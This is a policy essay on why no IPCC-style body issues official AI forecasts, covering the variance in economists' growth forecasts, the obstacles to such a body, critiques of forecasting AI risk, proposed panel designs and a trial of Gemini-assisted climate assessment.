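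Growth forecasts can differ because forecasters disagree about AI or because they disagree about the economy, and the overall forecasts don't show which. For example, Ana and Ben might agree completely about AI but forecast growth of 3 and 5 per cent because they disagree about the economy. Cara and Dan might also forecast 3 and 5 per cent, even though both expect growth of 2 per cent without rapid AI and 6 per cent with it. Their forecasts differ because Cara gives rapid AI a 25 per cent chance and Dan gives it 75.

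Each part of the variance divides again, into people's own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another:

| Share of total variance | Ana and Ben | Cara and Dan | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 0% | 0% | 79% | 57% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 33% | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 67% | 75% | 5% | 3.5% |
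| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0% | 25% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement among the economists accounts for about 16.4 per cent of the variance in their growth forecasts. Nearly all of this disagreement is about how much growth to expect in a given scenario for AI progress. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which remains large even when they are told how good AI will be.

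### How far the result can be trusted

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, most forecasters accept the same economic reasoning but differ over whether AI will become capable enough to transform the economy.

The two conclusions are partly about different people. Cunningham compared published forecasts, and the most extreme of these make different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes it will take over 4.6 per cent of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume it will take over all of them. Most of the experts in the survey were economists, whose growth forecasts were fairly similar across the three scenarios. If people expect better AI to have little effect on growth, their disagreements about AI will have little effect on their growth forecasts, so little of the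 variance can lie between scenarios. In an invented example by Karger and colleagues, rapid AI brings growth of 6 or 8 per cent, and 89 per cent of the variance lies between scenarios. A survey of people who expect explosive growth might well support Cunningham's conclusion.

Forecasters can agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree about its effect on growth. Moll and Imas share the AI industry's expectations about capabilities but reject its expectations about growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year. Better evidence about AI's capabilities would not resolve that disagreement.

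The timing of the scenarios is a more serious weakness. They describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts "for 2030" cover the average from 2025 to 2029, before AI has reached the level described. Even an economist who expected an enormous effect might put little of it in those years. The forecasts for 2050 extend far beyond the scenarios, which don't specify what happens to AI after 2030. Two economists could both assume rapid progress until then but imagine very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. The pattern is the same at both dates, so it probably isn't just a product of either problem, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

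Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The organisers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which changed the results little. They also cut off the combined distributions at 10 per cent growth when they calculated the variance, so the most extreme views counted for less.

The survey covers only the United States, and an international panel would need figures for other countries. The OECD expects gains in several other G7 economies to be up to 50 per cent smaller than in the United States. Within Europe, IMF economists estimated that Luxembourg could gain more than four times as much as Romania, largely because a larger share of its people work in offices.

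### Would fixing a scenario help?

The IPCC avoids much disagreement by giving a separate range of warming for each emissions path, because warming depends heavily on the path. If the seven new climate scenarios were equally likely, an assumption made only for comparison, specifying the scenario would remove about 60 per cent of the variance in warming by 2100 in Hausfather's results. Specifying whether AI progress follows the rapid scenario or one of the other two removes only 5 per cent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. This would rise to only about 8 per cent if rapid progress had a 50 per cent chance.

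The standard deviation of the economists' combined growth forecast is 1.5 percentage points. It falls to 1.4 if they are told that AI progress will be slow or moderate, but rises to 2.0 if they are told that it will be rapid. Learning that AI progress will be rapid would therefore make a ministry less certain about economic growth.

A panel on AI could narrow its ranges by specifying more in each scenario, such as how many tasks companies hand over to AI and how much money they save. If it fixed all four of Acemoglu's inputs, forecasters could disagree only about what the formula omits. The MIT Stone Center has put the formula online so that anyone can enter their own values. A ministry that did so would have to decide whether companies will find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of the exposed tasks or 50 per cent, which is one of the questions it would want the panel to answer.

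## Why has no such body formed for AI forecasts?

Nobody has the authority to settle such questions for governments in general. People attribute this to a shortage of experts, weak models, the speed of AI, corporate secrecy, the lack of a treaty or rivalry between states. We can test these explanations against climate science. If climate science faced the same obstacle in 1988, when governments set up the IPCC, that obstacle cannot be decisive on its own. By this test, weak models and the lack of a user explain the most, and the shortage of experts explains the least.

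### The shortage of experts

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. The reports behind his estimates draw on computer science, neuroscience, animal behaviour, probability theory and economic history, and few people know all of these well. Karnofsky compares relying on AI researchers for these forecasts to relying on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from forecasting what it will do.

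Karnofsky also doubted that the question suits any academic field. Political scientists explain how governments and voters affect each other, but predicting the next election is mostly left to a different group of people. Similarly, economists explain why recessions happen, while traders bet on next month's prices. Forecasting AI is closer to election forecasting or trading. This could be a problem for a body like the IPCC, which assesses published research, because such forecasters may write few papers.

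Several groups founded since then work on the question full time, including Epoch AI, METR, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. They are not yet the mature field that Karnofsky's imagined sceptic demands, with hundreds or thousands of experts who criticise one another's work. Research on AI itself is plentiful. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that one leading conference received more than 25,000 submissions that year, yet basic facts, such as what people use AI models for, remain scarce. AI researchers also give less prestige to reviews of existing evidence than to new findings, and Bommasani knew of no established process for turning the evidence into a scientific consensus on policy.

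Like AI forecasting, climate change did not belong to one discipline in the 1980s, as the mix of scientists at Villach showed. But the WMO and an international council of scientific unions sponsored meetings on climate change, whereas Karnofsky could not see what a natural institutional home for AI forecasting would look like. The shortage of experts was a good explanation for the lack of such a body in 2021, but it is a weaker one now.

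### No tested model

AI research lacks widely accepted methods for long-term forecasting, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI website. Climate scientists, by contrast, have large datasets and complex models.

They had much less of both in 1988. The oldest projection that Hausfather and colleagues later checked dated from 1970, so there were fewer than 20 years of temperatures to compare it with. Governments agreed to consult the IPCC before anyone had a long record of successful projections.

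Climate scientists could base their forecasts on physics, but AI forecasters have only trends, which can end when companies change their methods. The trends also don't give a treasury the growth forecast it needs, because economists' forecasts differ almost as much even when they assume the same AI capabilities.

AI forecasters have little history to draw on. The benchmark for transformative AI is a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and two cases are too few to reliably estimate how often such changes happen. Climate scientists, by contrast, can study several ancient climates as well as recent warming.

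Still, some forecasts remain in use without a tested model. Japan has asked experts since 1971 when they expect new technologies to arrive, and its government still uses the answers. The lack of a model makes official projections risky to publish, but a government could produce them if it wanted them enough.

### The speed of AI

An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years. In six and a half years the world emits about 260 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at the present rate, which adds about 0.1°C of warming. A projection from the start of the cycle is still usable at the end. METR's time horizon was recently doubling every 4.6 months, and six and a half years contain 17 such periods:

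2¹⁷ ≈ 130,000

If the trend continued, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 130,000-fold in the time it takes to produce one assessment. The trend may well not last that long, but even much slower growth would leave the report describing obsolete systems, a problem climate science did not have in 1988.

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* says the biggest challenge is time. It says the IPCC took nearly a decade to get started and two more years to produce its first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years. Counting from the second Villach meeting in 1985, however, the IPCC's first report took five years, arriving in 1990. The UN panel's first comprehensive report on AI is due in 2027, about four years after the Bletchley summit in 2023. By this measure, governments have organised at least as quickly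 for AI as they did for climate, but AI changes much more over such a period than the climate does.

A faster schedule is possible. The Congressional Budget Office and the International Energy Agency publish forecasts every year, and the UN panel must also report annually. But a faster schedule allows less scrutiny, since the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for an extensive review of drafts. A body could therefore still forecast AI at the speed required, but not by following the IPCC's procedure.

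### Evidence inside companies

Prime Minister Andy Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November 2026. He pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). For sea-level rise, a head of government can consult the IPCC and does not have to ask an oil company.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, depends on the companies too. In a letter to Burnham, it described how much AI research AI was already doing. Part of the evidence was OpenAI's own estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth roughly twice what the company paid its researchers, not counting shares (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). An outsider would struggle to check that figure.

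Expertise has also moved into companies. In 2011, 42 per cent of people who completed doctorates in AI stayed in universities. By 2022 fewer than 20 per cent did, and more than 70 per cent went to industry, according to the article on the OECD's website. Companies hold much of the data on how AI affects people, and a review of the major developers found that they published almost none of it.

AI companies have an interest in what forecasters conclude. A forecast of rapid progress may attract investors, but it may also persuade governments to regulate, so it is hard to guess which way a company would want to mislead. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the governments negotiating the UN panel disagreed about much else but broadly agreed on the need to protect it from big technology firms.

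Fossil fuel companies also had a large stake in climate projections, and an industry lobby attacked the IPCC in the 1990s. But scientists at universities and public agencies could measure the air and the oceans without a company's permission.

This obstacle matters less for long-range projections, because outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, and a delay of a few months makes little difference to a projection for 2035. It matters more for the question of how much AI speeds up AI research, because any speedup happens inside companies first. The AI Futures Project moved its dates after METR published an estimate for one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept its data private, the forecasters would have missed what they regarded as the most important evidence of the autumn.

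### No treaty to inform

In 1988 governments had no climate treaty but were already considering one. They asked the IPCC to review elements for "a possible future international convention on climate", according to the mandate quoted by Bommasani. The panel's later reports accompanied the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, so negotiators needed its findings by certain dates. The current dispute over the IPCC's timetable is so bitter partly because another such deadline is approaching.

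The nearest equivalent for AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the forum's outputs as summaries by the co-chairs and contributions to other UN processes. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

Governments did not agree on what the problem was. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was the only recurring theme that looked likely to produce commitments. The co-chairs' summary identified four areas of emerging convergence, including AI's promise for sustainable development and the gap between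 countries in computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Protecting children also stood out among the recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

To discuss these subjects, governments mostly need to know what is happening now, such as which countries lack data centres or how people use AI to harm children. They do not need a range for productivity growth in 2035. The Dialogue's second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could change this a little, because its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities for governing AI. If governments then set a target for giving poorer countries computing power by a certain year, somebody would have to project how much those countries would need. Without such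 a commitment, the Dialogue will probably use the UN panel's descriptions and not need projections.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would address company secrecy more directly than the lack of a user. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Openness and independent checks would give forecasters some of the evidence they now lack.

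The compact might also create some demand for a forecast. Burnham justified it by warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and governments that take the warning seriously will want to know when that could happen. But the compact is still a proposal, and the British government has promised draft standards for it but no projections.

Forecasts can also inform decisions outside a treaty, as the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts do for the US Congress. Finance ministries could use AI forecasts in the same way, but they have not jointly asked anyone to forecast how AI will affect growth and tax revenue.

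### Rivalry between states

When the General Assembly voted on the UN panel's members, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the UN record, and called both the panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach. She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The Associated Press reported that she also said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

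The complaint about regulation does not fit the panel well, because its reports are not allowed to recommend policies. The complaint about sovereignty is stronger. The United States cannot change a sentence in the panel's reports, whereas at the IPCC it could challenge every line of a summary. In the 1980s, American officials responded to independent scientists by proposing a body that governments would control. Giving governments similar control over an AI panel would answer part of the American objection, but it would probably not be enough, because the United States is now leaving the IPCC as well.

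China voted for the members. Its delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use and govern AI. Song Haitao, a Chinese panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, also spoke about this at the Global Dialogue. He said that the uneven spread of infrastructure and advanced models leaves developing countries unable to evaluate the technology, audit its safety or set standards, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported. He praised China's work on capacity-building through the UN and recommended open-source AI to help those countries meet local needs. Panel members speak for themselves, but Song's views on this subject are hard to distinguish from the Chinese government's.

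Developing countries have similar priorities. When the Assembly created the panel, Iraq's delegate, speaking for their bloc, the Group of 77 and China, stressed sovereignty and equity. He warned that the bloc's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up on capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for these countries. It warns that they may come to depend on foreign systems, some trained on these countries' national data, and insists that a handful of large economies cannot decide how to govern AI. The consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank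 capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety, according to IT-Online.

None of this is opposition to forecasts. But a projection of what the best AI will be able to do in 2035 mainly answers a question rich countries ask. A government in a country with few data centres would rather know how having to rent AI from abroad would affect its exports and wages, and there is less evidence on that.

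The IPCC formed in 1988 despite rivalry between countries. The Cold War had not ended, and many developing countries distrusted assessments made without them. Unlike with AI today, however, the United States wanted a panel, and no country could gain a military advantage by getting ahead of others on climate change. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the United States and China are moving further apart over AI.

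### Which explanations matter most

Rivalry between governments does not seem to be the main obstacle, since governments that trust one another have no shared projections either. The International Energy Agency began as a group of oil importers, and its outlooks became influential well beyond that group. America's allies could do the same for AI, but the OECD and the countries behind the International AI Safety Report have produced scenarios without probabilities. Britain ruled out estimating how likely its own scenarios were, even though it had no rivals to satisfy in writing them.

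| Explanation, from strongest to weakest | Did climate science face it in 1988? | What it explains about AI |
|---|---|---|
| No tested model | Partly: the projections were untested, but not the physics | Why even single governments avoid dated projections |
| No user | Partly: there was no treaty, but governments had one in mind | Why nobody has ordered projections in spite of the weak models |
| Rivalry between states | Yes, but the United States wanted a panel | Why some governments might reject the projections |
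| Private evidence | No | Why outsiders learn late how far AI is automating AI research |
| Speed | No | Why a body could not copy the IPCC's procedure |
| Shortage of experts | Partly | Why there was little research to assess before about 2022 |

The order of the top two reasons is debatable. Japan's surveys suggest that a government with a regular need for forecasts will accept a weak method, which supports putting the lack of a user first. The British fiscal watchdog is evidence for the reverse order. It could clearly use a projection of AI's effects, but its 50-year baseline still relies on a single average rate of productivity growth, and published estimates vary too widely to support a better one.

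Rivalry would rank first if the question were only why governments do not all accept the same figures. The speed of AI progress and private evidence rank low, even though climate science faced neither problem, because forecasters have partly worked around them with yearly updates and tests of released models.

### The case against official forecasts

Weak forecasting models may be a reason not to want such a body. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this case about forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the premise that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, so it must be able to justify any probability it relies on.

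An estimate of risk can be based on past events, theory or personal judgement. A car insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers. The risk from a giant asteroid can be estimated by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how large an impact would be catastrophic. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

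A good track record would normally help an official to choose between them, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that it cannot do so for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred. Suppose each forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. On the events they disagree about, their expected scores differ by at most about 0.01, so across all events

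average difference in score ≤ 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Luck moves the average score by far more than that unless there are a great many forecasts. The number needed to show reliably which forecaster is better grows roughly as one over the fourth power of the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give:

1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts

The problem nearly disappears for larger probabilities. If the cautious forecaster refused to go below 20 per cent, the same rule of thumb gives about 600 forecasts (1 ÷ 0.2⁴), which a panel could collect within a few years. A product manager at Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets others see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good argument for forecasts of benchmark scores or employment, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of extinction.

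Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects are "more achievable and meaningful", and that lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, need not satisfy every reasonable person. But they want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, policymakers to ignore surveys that only report researchers' average answers, and the outcomes being forecast to be meaningful. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought governments could learn very little from it.

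One reader of the essay argued that it is hard to say what would happen without government action on AI, a difficulty that would also affect economic projections. Climate scientists can describe a world without climate policy because a company with no incentive to cut its emissions has little reason to do so. AI companies, however, have commercial reasons to make their systems controllable whatever governments do. Another reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they can hardly be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

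Their later work is about the economic and social questions. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a technology with large effects, like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of change. They are founding a research organisation to measure how AI spreads, what holds it back, and how close it is to automating AI research. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. A consensus body would need such measurements to replace guesses about how many tasks companies will hand over to AI, so two of the best-known critics of AI forecasts are helping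 to collect the evidence that would improve them.

### Acting before a consensus exists

Karnofsky sympathises with sceptics who find the discussion of AI timelines small, homogeneous and insular, but thinks they are wrong to wait for a mature field to reach a consensus before engaging with it.

One reason is that AI forecasting has had little time to develop as a field. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not exist. He argues that waiting decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions would be a very bad idea. His argument has become stronger since 2021, because AI has reached several milestones years before most experts expected.

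Karnofsky also hopes that publishing a wrong answer will attract people who can correct it. Open Philanthropy turned its vague ideas into detailed reports and paid outside experts to review them, partly to find any fatal flaws. Critics did correct LEAP after it reported a share of votes as a probability. Official numbers are harder to correct. Researchers kept using RCP8.5 as the expected future for years after others had called it implausible, and a projection approved by governments could mislead people for just as long. A body that counted on critics to correct its forecasts would need a quick way to withdraw its mistakes.

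The last reason is that people who always wait for a consensus will never act early on anything important. Karnofsky accepts some risk of self-delusion for the sake of "doing the right thing when it counts most". That trade-off is reasonable for a foundation spending its own money, but less so for a government when other people would suffer the consequences of its mistake, which is the situation that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

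Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with Karnofsky less than they seem to. They are right that no official body should publish a probability of extinction and invite governments to restrict companies based on it, but Karnofsky is also right that the lack of a consensus is a poor reason to delay preparing. A projection of growth or tax revenue is an intermediate case, because it restricts nobody but can still lead a government to borrow too much or too little.

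Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies on extinction risk that would help even if the risk were negligible. A treasury cannot avoid forecasting AI so easily, because any rate of productivity growth it assumes for the 2040s implies an assumption about how much AI will have affected productivity by then, even if its staff have not considered it.

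## What designs have been proposed, and what does each give up?

A treasury that wants help with this assumption can look at several designs for an advisory body, though most were written for other readers. In July 2026 a group of economists warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" but did not design an institution, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that their statement contains only three warnings.

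In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. Eight days later they and five others, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, published design principles for the panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports, one slow and one fast. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to build consensus among scientists. The most recent design comes from a workshop of 22 experts on modelling AI's risks, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

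| Proposal | Owner | Writers | How often | Forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI Safety | Not settled | Computer scientists and other researchers | "Regularly" | Yes, including dates for technical milestones |
| Pouget and colleagues: UN report | UN member states | Scientists, with policymakers involved in drafting | Every few years | Left to the independent report |
| Pouget and colleagues: independent report | An international organisation acts as host | Independent academics | At least once a year | Yes, about advanced AI |
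| Bommasani: consensus at NeurIPS | The conference | AI researchers | Yearly, at the conference | No |
| Jackson and colleagues: combined risk models | Not settled | Several teams build models and one body combines them | When important evidence changes | Estimates of how likely and severe certain harms are |

### Timelines without the economy

Only the 2023 panel and the independent report would clearly forecast AI's progress. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted governments to know where AI models "might be in three years", and the design principles add "estimated timelines for technological milestones". But the panel would deal only with safety and security and leave everything else to other bodies. The independent report would concentrate on the risks of advanced AI, and neither would project growth, wages or tax revenue.

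The UN report could cover more economics because it would address AI's benefits as well as its risks. However, Pouget and colleagues want to keep forecasting away from governments, which could easily politicise it. Under their plan, the UN report is therefore the less suited of the two reports to making projections.

The other two proposals cover neither AI timelines nor growth. Bommasani suggests starting with two questions about regulating today's AI: which tests of a model to trust, and which models a law should apply to. For example, an American executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and researchers disagree about whether such thresholds identify the riskiest models. The workshop discussed cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and some ways of losing control of AI. Jackson and colleagues explicitly exclude job losses, although they think some of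 the same methods might apply to them.

An undated forum post, *A center applying epistemic best practices to predicting & evaluating AI progress*, proposes something closer to a forecasting body. The centre would train forecasters, report on how capable particular AI systems are, and get people who disagree to work together. It would have no economic programme either.

### What government approval buys

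Suleyman and Schmidt admired the IPCC for gathering other people's research without doing its own, and wanted their panel to do the same, but led by researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats". This leaves out the governments that make up the IPCC and approve its summaries. The panel might be scientifically credible, and its three-year outlook would be relevant to policy, but no government would have agreed to its findings. The design principles list broad international support as a matter for further discussion.

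Government approval of IPCC summaries helps in climate negotiations. Bommasani explains that once governments have endorsed a summary, they are not supposed to renegotiate its content in the UN climate talks. A country that has approved a warming figure will find it awkward to dispute that figure when it bargains over emissions.

Pouget and colleagues want the UN report on AI to have this kind of support. They also value the drafting itself, because the officials involved go on to work on national policy and in other international meetings. Separate working groups would keep the report useful to countries at different stages of AI development. However, the process would be slow, would require expertise from every participating government, and may dilute the science. They concede that copying the IPCC may be too ambitious, since similar bodies have not gained the same influence.

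The UN has since chosen a different design, closer to that of the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and it avoids discussing the economic benefits of nuclear technology. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might weaken the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

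The American vote against the panel's members fits the warning about legitimacy, though the United States is also leaving the IPCC. In return, the UN got a published preliminary report four months after its panel first met, which would hardly have been possible if governments had needed to agree on each sentence.

Government approval would also be less useful for AI than it is for climate, because governments are not negotiating an AI treaty in which they could hold one another to an agreed number. An unapproved report can still be influential. Pouget and colleagues note that the UN drew on the Stern Review, a 2006 analysis of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, even though the two had no formal link. The review is an encouraging precedent for an economic report on AI, but by 2006 the IPCC had spent 18 years getting governments to accept the underlying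 climate science.

A single government could also set up its own forecaster. The think tank Policy Exchange has proposed a British "Office for Superintelligence" modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. It would advise public bodies and check how well prepared the government was for AI. Britain could create it without negotiating with other countries, but they would have no reason to accept its figures.

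Comparing a new body to the IPCC can reduce support for it. After the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* called the idea "bad" and described the IPCC's reports as "supposedly authoritative". People who distrust the IPCC on climate change are unlikely to support a similar body for AI.

### Finding a home for a faster report

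Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the independent report. The OECD has long produced yearly expert reports, but China would be unlikely to join as an equal partner. The network of government AI safety institutes has close contacts with companies, but it has few members, mostly rich countries. The International Science Council, which coordinates scientific organisations around the world, is more inclusive and independent, but it often has to raise money project by project.

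Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that other researchers at Oxford prefer the safety institutes and want them to publish joint reports. The OECD would probably suit finance ministries better, since it already forecasts growth. Pouget and colleagues wanted Britain to keep the International AI Safety Report going only until a permanent host took over, but Britain's institute was still helping to run it for the 2026 edition.

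Bommasani's choice, NeurIPS, has the advantage of already bringing AI researchers together. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bommasani proposes three cheap trials:

- A standing working group would lead discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- For one year, a special track would invite papers that help to form a consensus, such as analyses of why studies conflict.
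- The conference would hold a debate on a disputed question and survey researchers before and after the event.

The surveys could show whether hearing the arguments changes anyone's mind, which a yearly average can't show. But a conference has no authority over governments. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. Cash and colleagues set a broader test, in which officials also ask whether anyone considered their country's concerns.

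Credibility is a problem too, because NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which also sends many of the participants. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest among paper reviewers. But NeurIPS can't replace the industry's money and staff, as it can a reviewer with a conflict, without changing the whole conference.

SCSP, an American think tank, proposes that governments pay most of the costs of a proposed international forum called FAIRR, and that companies pay a smaller share, divided according to their market value. This would make the forum look less dependent on companies, but government money has risks too. At the IPCC, governments that disagreed about the timetable also held up the budget.

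Any host would need information that companies keep private. Suleyman, Schmidt and their co-authors hoped that companies would share it with a panel that protected their intellectual property. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would combine companies' data and remove sensitive details before publishing it. Participants in the 2026 workshop pointed to a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a safety reporting system because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. But outsiders cannot fully check a forecast based on confidential data.

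### One answer or several

Bommasani worries that competing attempts to build consensus would split the field. Pouget and colleagues argue instead that no single institution can be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They propose two reports with some shared advisers and joint events but separate schedules. However, if the reports reached different conclusions about AI's progress, governments could choose whichever they preferred.

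The 2026 workshop's design avoids some of this conflict. Several teams would build their own models, and one body would compare the results and present an overall view, much as the IPCC does with climate models. Governments would have more reason to trust the results if models with different assumptions produced similar ones. If the results differed, the body could look for the assumption responsible.

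Models can also be useful when their numbers disagree. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks at £1 billion and another at £10 billion, but the same safeguard prevents the most harm in both. A minister can choose that safeguard without knowing which estimate is right. Disagreement is a bigger problem for a treasury, which needs to know how much tax revenue to expect.

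A more detailed model is not necessarily better, because each added input could be related to any of the others. A model with five uncertain inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a case for keeping models simple when data are scarce.

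To keep the estimates relevant, participants generally wanted teams to update the models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. A treasury would still need to know that a current figure would be ready for its yearly budget.

The workshop did not settle who would run the central body or how to protect it. Involving more people may make it more legitimate, but it also makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. Jackson and colleagues expect AI companies to push for low estimates of risk, as some governments have at the IPCC. They also say the IPCC has tended to understate the pace of climate change. The old projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked do not support that claim for global temperature, since more of them predicted too much warming than too little.

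Bommasani argues that the IPCC's search for consensus favours the expected outcome and plays down extreme ones. A panel of economists, for example, might agree on growth of about 2.5 per cent and leave out the small chance of 10 per cent, which would disrupt a budget far more. A body that published each model's results separately would be less likely to omit that possibility.

All these designs also depend on having enough good research to assess. Trager (2024), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposes an IPCC-like Commission on Frontier AI but warns that it would have limited scientific research to draw on. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes starting with the research, through an independent institution with a long time horizon, inspired by the RAND Corporation's work on nuclear strategy. This is partly because even "AI safety" means at least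 four different things to different groups. Such an institution could give a later panel better material, but it would not quickly produce a number for a ministry to use.

### Could AI shorten an assessment?

A government-approved report would take less time if AI could do much of the work. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach in November and December 2025, in which 13 climate scientists worked with Google's Gemini. The group included Hausfather and Katharine Mach, and many members had led work on IPCC or similar reports. The scientists assessed the stability of a system of Atlantic currents that carries heat and helps regulate the climate. The topic was a demanding test because the evidence on it conflicts.

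Gemini drafted an outline, which the scientists revised. Gemini then wrote the sections, drawing on a collection of about 1,660 papers, and small groups of scientists corrected and expanded them. Gemini combined the sections, and four of the scientists made a last pass. Over five weeks, the group went through 104 versions and produced a report of about 8,000 words.

The software recorded 46 hours and 33 minutes of work, or about three and a half hours per scientist. Participants estimated that a similar report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies that AI made them two to four times as fast. This figure is rough because the log didn't include reading done outside the software, and no second group wrote the same report without AI. Four of the 13 scientists thought they had worked more than ten times as fast, which would mean the report would have taken at least 465 hours without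 AI.

Most of Gemini's draft survived, but the scientists added a great deal:

| | Sentences | Matched in the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's draft | 131 | 123 (94%) |
| Final report | 288 | 120 (42%) |

The other 168 sentences in the final report contained ideas that were not in the draft. Buck and colleagues credit these to the scientists, but about four-fifths of all revisions used AI, so Gemini probably helped write some of them.

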